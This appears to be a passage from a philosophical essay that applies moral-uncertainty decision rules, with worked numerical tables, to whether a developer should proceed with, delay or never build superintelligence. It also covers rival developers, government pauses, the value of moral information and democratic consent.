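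Suppose Proceed adds a 25% risk of extinction and safety work again cuts the risk to a fifth, so Delay adds 5%. We keep the future-generations theory's benefit of 75 points and its loss of 1,250 from extinction, and adjust the present-people scores using Bostrom's life expectancies.

| Option | Present-people welfare (60%) | Future-generations theory (38%) | Weighted sum without the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
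| Proceed | 83 | −187.5 | −22 |
| Delay | 68 | 62.5 | 64 |
| Never | 0 | 50 | 19 |

Proceed now ranks below Never even without the ban, but My Favourite Theory and the median still recommend it. Under those two rules, she would take a 25% risk of ending humanity to gain 15 points on one theory while losing 250 on another. Delay still ranks first under equal ranges, equal variance, the Borda rule and a limit of 100. Its lead over Never in the weighted sum falls from 61 points to 45, so a finite penalty of about 2,270, down from 3,050, is enough for the ban to prevail. If the penalty is infinite, the verdict is Never, as it would be for a risk of one in a billion.

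The risk that remains after the safety work matters more. If it is above about 14%, Never beats Delay even with no credence in the ban. The ban changes the decision only when the remaining risk is low enough to be acceptable under the other theories, and an absolute ban is hardest to believe in those cases.

All this depends on the future-generations theory, which assumes that later lives will be good. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) describes a wider range of opinion. Derek Parfit believed that our descendants might make the future very good, which is weaker than believing that they will. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, and Todd May takes seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable because of what humans do to animals.

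Suppose the decision-maker moves some credence from the future-generations theory to a pessimistic mirror image of it, which scores Proceed at 100, Delay at 0 and Never at 50. With the original risks and no ban, Proceed overtakes Delay once the pessimistic theory has more than 10% credence. Part of her reason for building at once would then be that it might kill everyone. Few people would accept that as a reason to act, even if they shared the theory's pessimism about the future. Mogensen separates the question of whether survival is good from that of what people ought to do, and giving modest credence to some rule against killing everyone is one way to maintain that separation.

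### One developer among several

In the running example, the decision-maker controls whether the system exists, but a real developer has rivals. Suppose that if she never builds it, there is an 80% chance that a less careful company will, with a 10% risk of extinction. If she delays, there is a 50% chance that the rival launches first. Assume that the first launch determines the outcome.

| Option | Risk she imposes herself | Total risk |
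|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10% | 10% |
| Delay | 1% | 6% |
| Never | 0% | 8% |

The ban still allows only Never, while a ban on raising the total risk would allow Delay, which leaves humanity safer.

The history of the industry is a reason to be wary of a ban that counts only the total risk. Häggström writes that DeepMind set out to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI came from a similar ideal combined with distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI came from distrust of OpenAI. Each founder could claim to be lowering the total risk by building it before someone worse did, and the result was more companies in the race. Häggström compares the argument that someone else will build it anyway to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. The best practical argument for a ban on imposing risk is that it doesn't depend on such self-serving estimates.

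Rivals also limit what Delay can achieve. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one where the leading developer uses its lead for safety work, because it ends when a competitor catches up and needs no new authority to enforce it. But he estimates current leads at a few months. If safety work cuts the risk by 70% a year, a six-month lead would reduce a 10% risk only to about 5.5%. Reducing it to 2% would take 16 months.

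A longer pause needs governments, and Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong. Development might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Computing power might accumulate during the pause and make progress more abrupt when it ends. A temporary halt might also become permanent. Without the ban, Delay scores 80, Proceed 60 and Never 19, so if a pause has more than a 33% chance of becoming permanent, Proceed has a higher expected score than Delay.

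Strict enforcement can also lower expected value on the future-generations theory. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay arguing that reducing existential risk should not be the sole priority, describes a hypothetical strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioweapons from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable through lost diversity and more authoritarian control. The expected value is 99% of the best case without this government and 95% with it. By the same calculation, a regime that removed Delay's 2% risk but caused a similar loss of value would also make things worse. The ban as defined here doesn't require such a regime, since it forbids the decision-maker to impose a risk but doesn't oblige her to stop anyone else. A worldwide prohibition needs further support from theories that take the total risk into account.

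### Waiting to find out which theory is right

Delay gives the decision-maker time to think about ethics as well as safety. That thinking may produce what MacAskill and colleagues call moral information, meaning anything that should change a person's moral beliefs. They propose valuing it as the expected choiceworthiness of her decision with the information minus its expected choiceworthiness without it.

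In one example, a foundation has $10 million to spend on malaria nets or on campaigns against caged hens. Its leader is 99% sure that better conditions for hens have no value, and thinks there is a 1% chance that a cage-free year for a hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The nets are the better choice, since they provide 100,000 healthy years and the campaigns provide the equivalent of 38,000 in expectation. But if she learned that the 1% view was true, the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million healthy years. Learning the answer before she spends the money is therefore worth 1% of the 3.7 million difference, or 37,000 healthy years, and she should be willing to spend up to about 27% of her budget to find out.

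In the running example, suppose that breaking the ban carries a penalty of 500 points. Delay then scores 70. If the decision-maker could learn which theory is true before choosing among Proceed, Delay and Never, her expected score would be 98. Learning the true theory is therefore worth 28 points to her, nearly as much as the gap between Proceed and Delay on the present-people theory.

Real reflection is less conclusive. Suppose further study has a 5% chance of raising her credence in the ban to 21% and a 95% chance of lowering it to 1%. At 21% she would switch to Never and avoid an expected loss of about 56 points, so the study is worth about 2.8 points. Under Delay she loses nothing extra by studying, since she is waiting anyway, but the study has this value only if she can cancel the launch at the end. Bostrom makes the same point about safety tests, whose value depends on whether decision-makers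 will act on the results.

With an infinite penalty, ordinary study of ethics has no value to a decision-maker. Information has value only if it might change her choice, and Never comes out best whether she thinks the ban has a 21% chance of being correct or a one-in-a-billion chance. Unless a proof brings her credence to exactly zero, nothing she learns about ethics will affect what she does about AI, which seems to me a serious defect in the rule.

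Extinction would end moral learning, which counts against Proceed on any theory that might later turn out to be true. A successful launch could also affect moral learning. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the arrival of advanced AI could fix values and the distribution of power for a very long time, and it lists postponement, which would give humanity longer to deliberate, among the ways to improve the outcome. It also mentions AI that could help people reflect on ethics, so launching might bring some of the learning sooner. How these effects balance depends on whether people could still change course after the launch.

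If a pause leaves the choice open, Delay consists of two acts, waiting now and launching later, and only the launch adds a risk of extinction. An absolutist who judges each act separately can therefore accept waiting. In that case, the rules that recommend Never and those that recommend Delay both support waiting this year.

### One person's doubt and other people's consent

So far we have considered one person dividing her credence among theories, but a decision about superintelligence affects everyone. Häggström's main complaint about Bostrom's paper is that it never mentions consent. He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, not of everyone. He points out that giving each person a right to refuse would amount to a prohibition, and would have stopped much of the technology that made the world richer. In the earlier paper, he asks for elections in which voters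 understand the risk and campaigns give it a central place.

The unanimity problem resembles the one in the moral parliament, where the ban regained its veto once every party had to agree and Never was the default. But a party of citizens differs from a share of one person's credence. A decision-maker who gives the ban 2% credence is almost sure that it is false, whereas if 2% of humanity believes it, 160 million people may be entirely sure that she is wronging them. Sepielli replied to Lockhart that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. So a person may trim a theory she finds extreme without wronging anybody, but a government that ignored 160 million objectors would owe them a justification.

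Consent could also change what the ban forbids. Someone who supports the ban because she thinks nobody may gamble with everyone's life for gain might drop her objection if everyone agreed to the gamble. A majority vote wouldn't satisfy her, because the minority and people not yet born wouldn't have agreed. Such a vote would satisfy someone whose complaint is that a handful of executives are deciding for the rest of us.

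A vote wouldn't measure moral opinion cleanly, because people's interests differ too. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. By his timing formula, it is worth waiting only about five months to cut the risk from 10% to 2% for someone with five years left, but more than five years for someone with 60 years left. He argues that the best date moves earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst off. He doubts that concern for relatives changes much, since some grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake but some young people would hurry for their grandparents'. So even citizens who all accepted the present-people theory could split over Proceed and Delay, and a 60% vote to launch wouldn't show that 60% of them thought launching was right.
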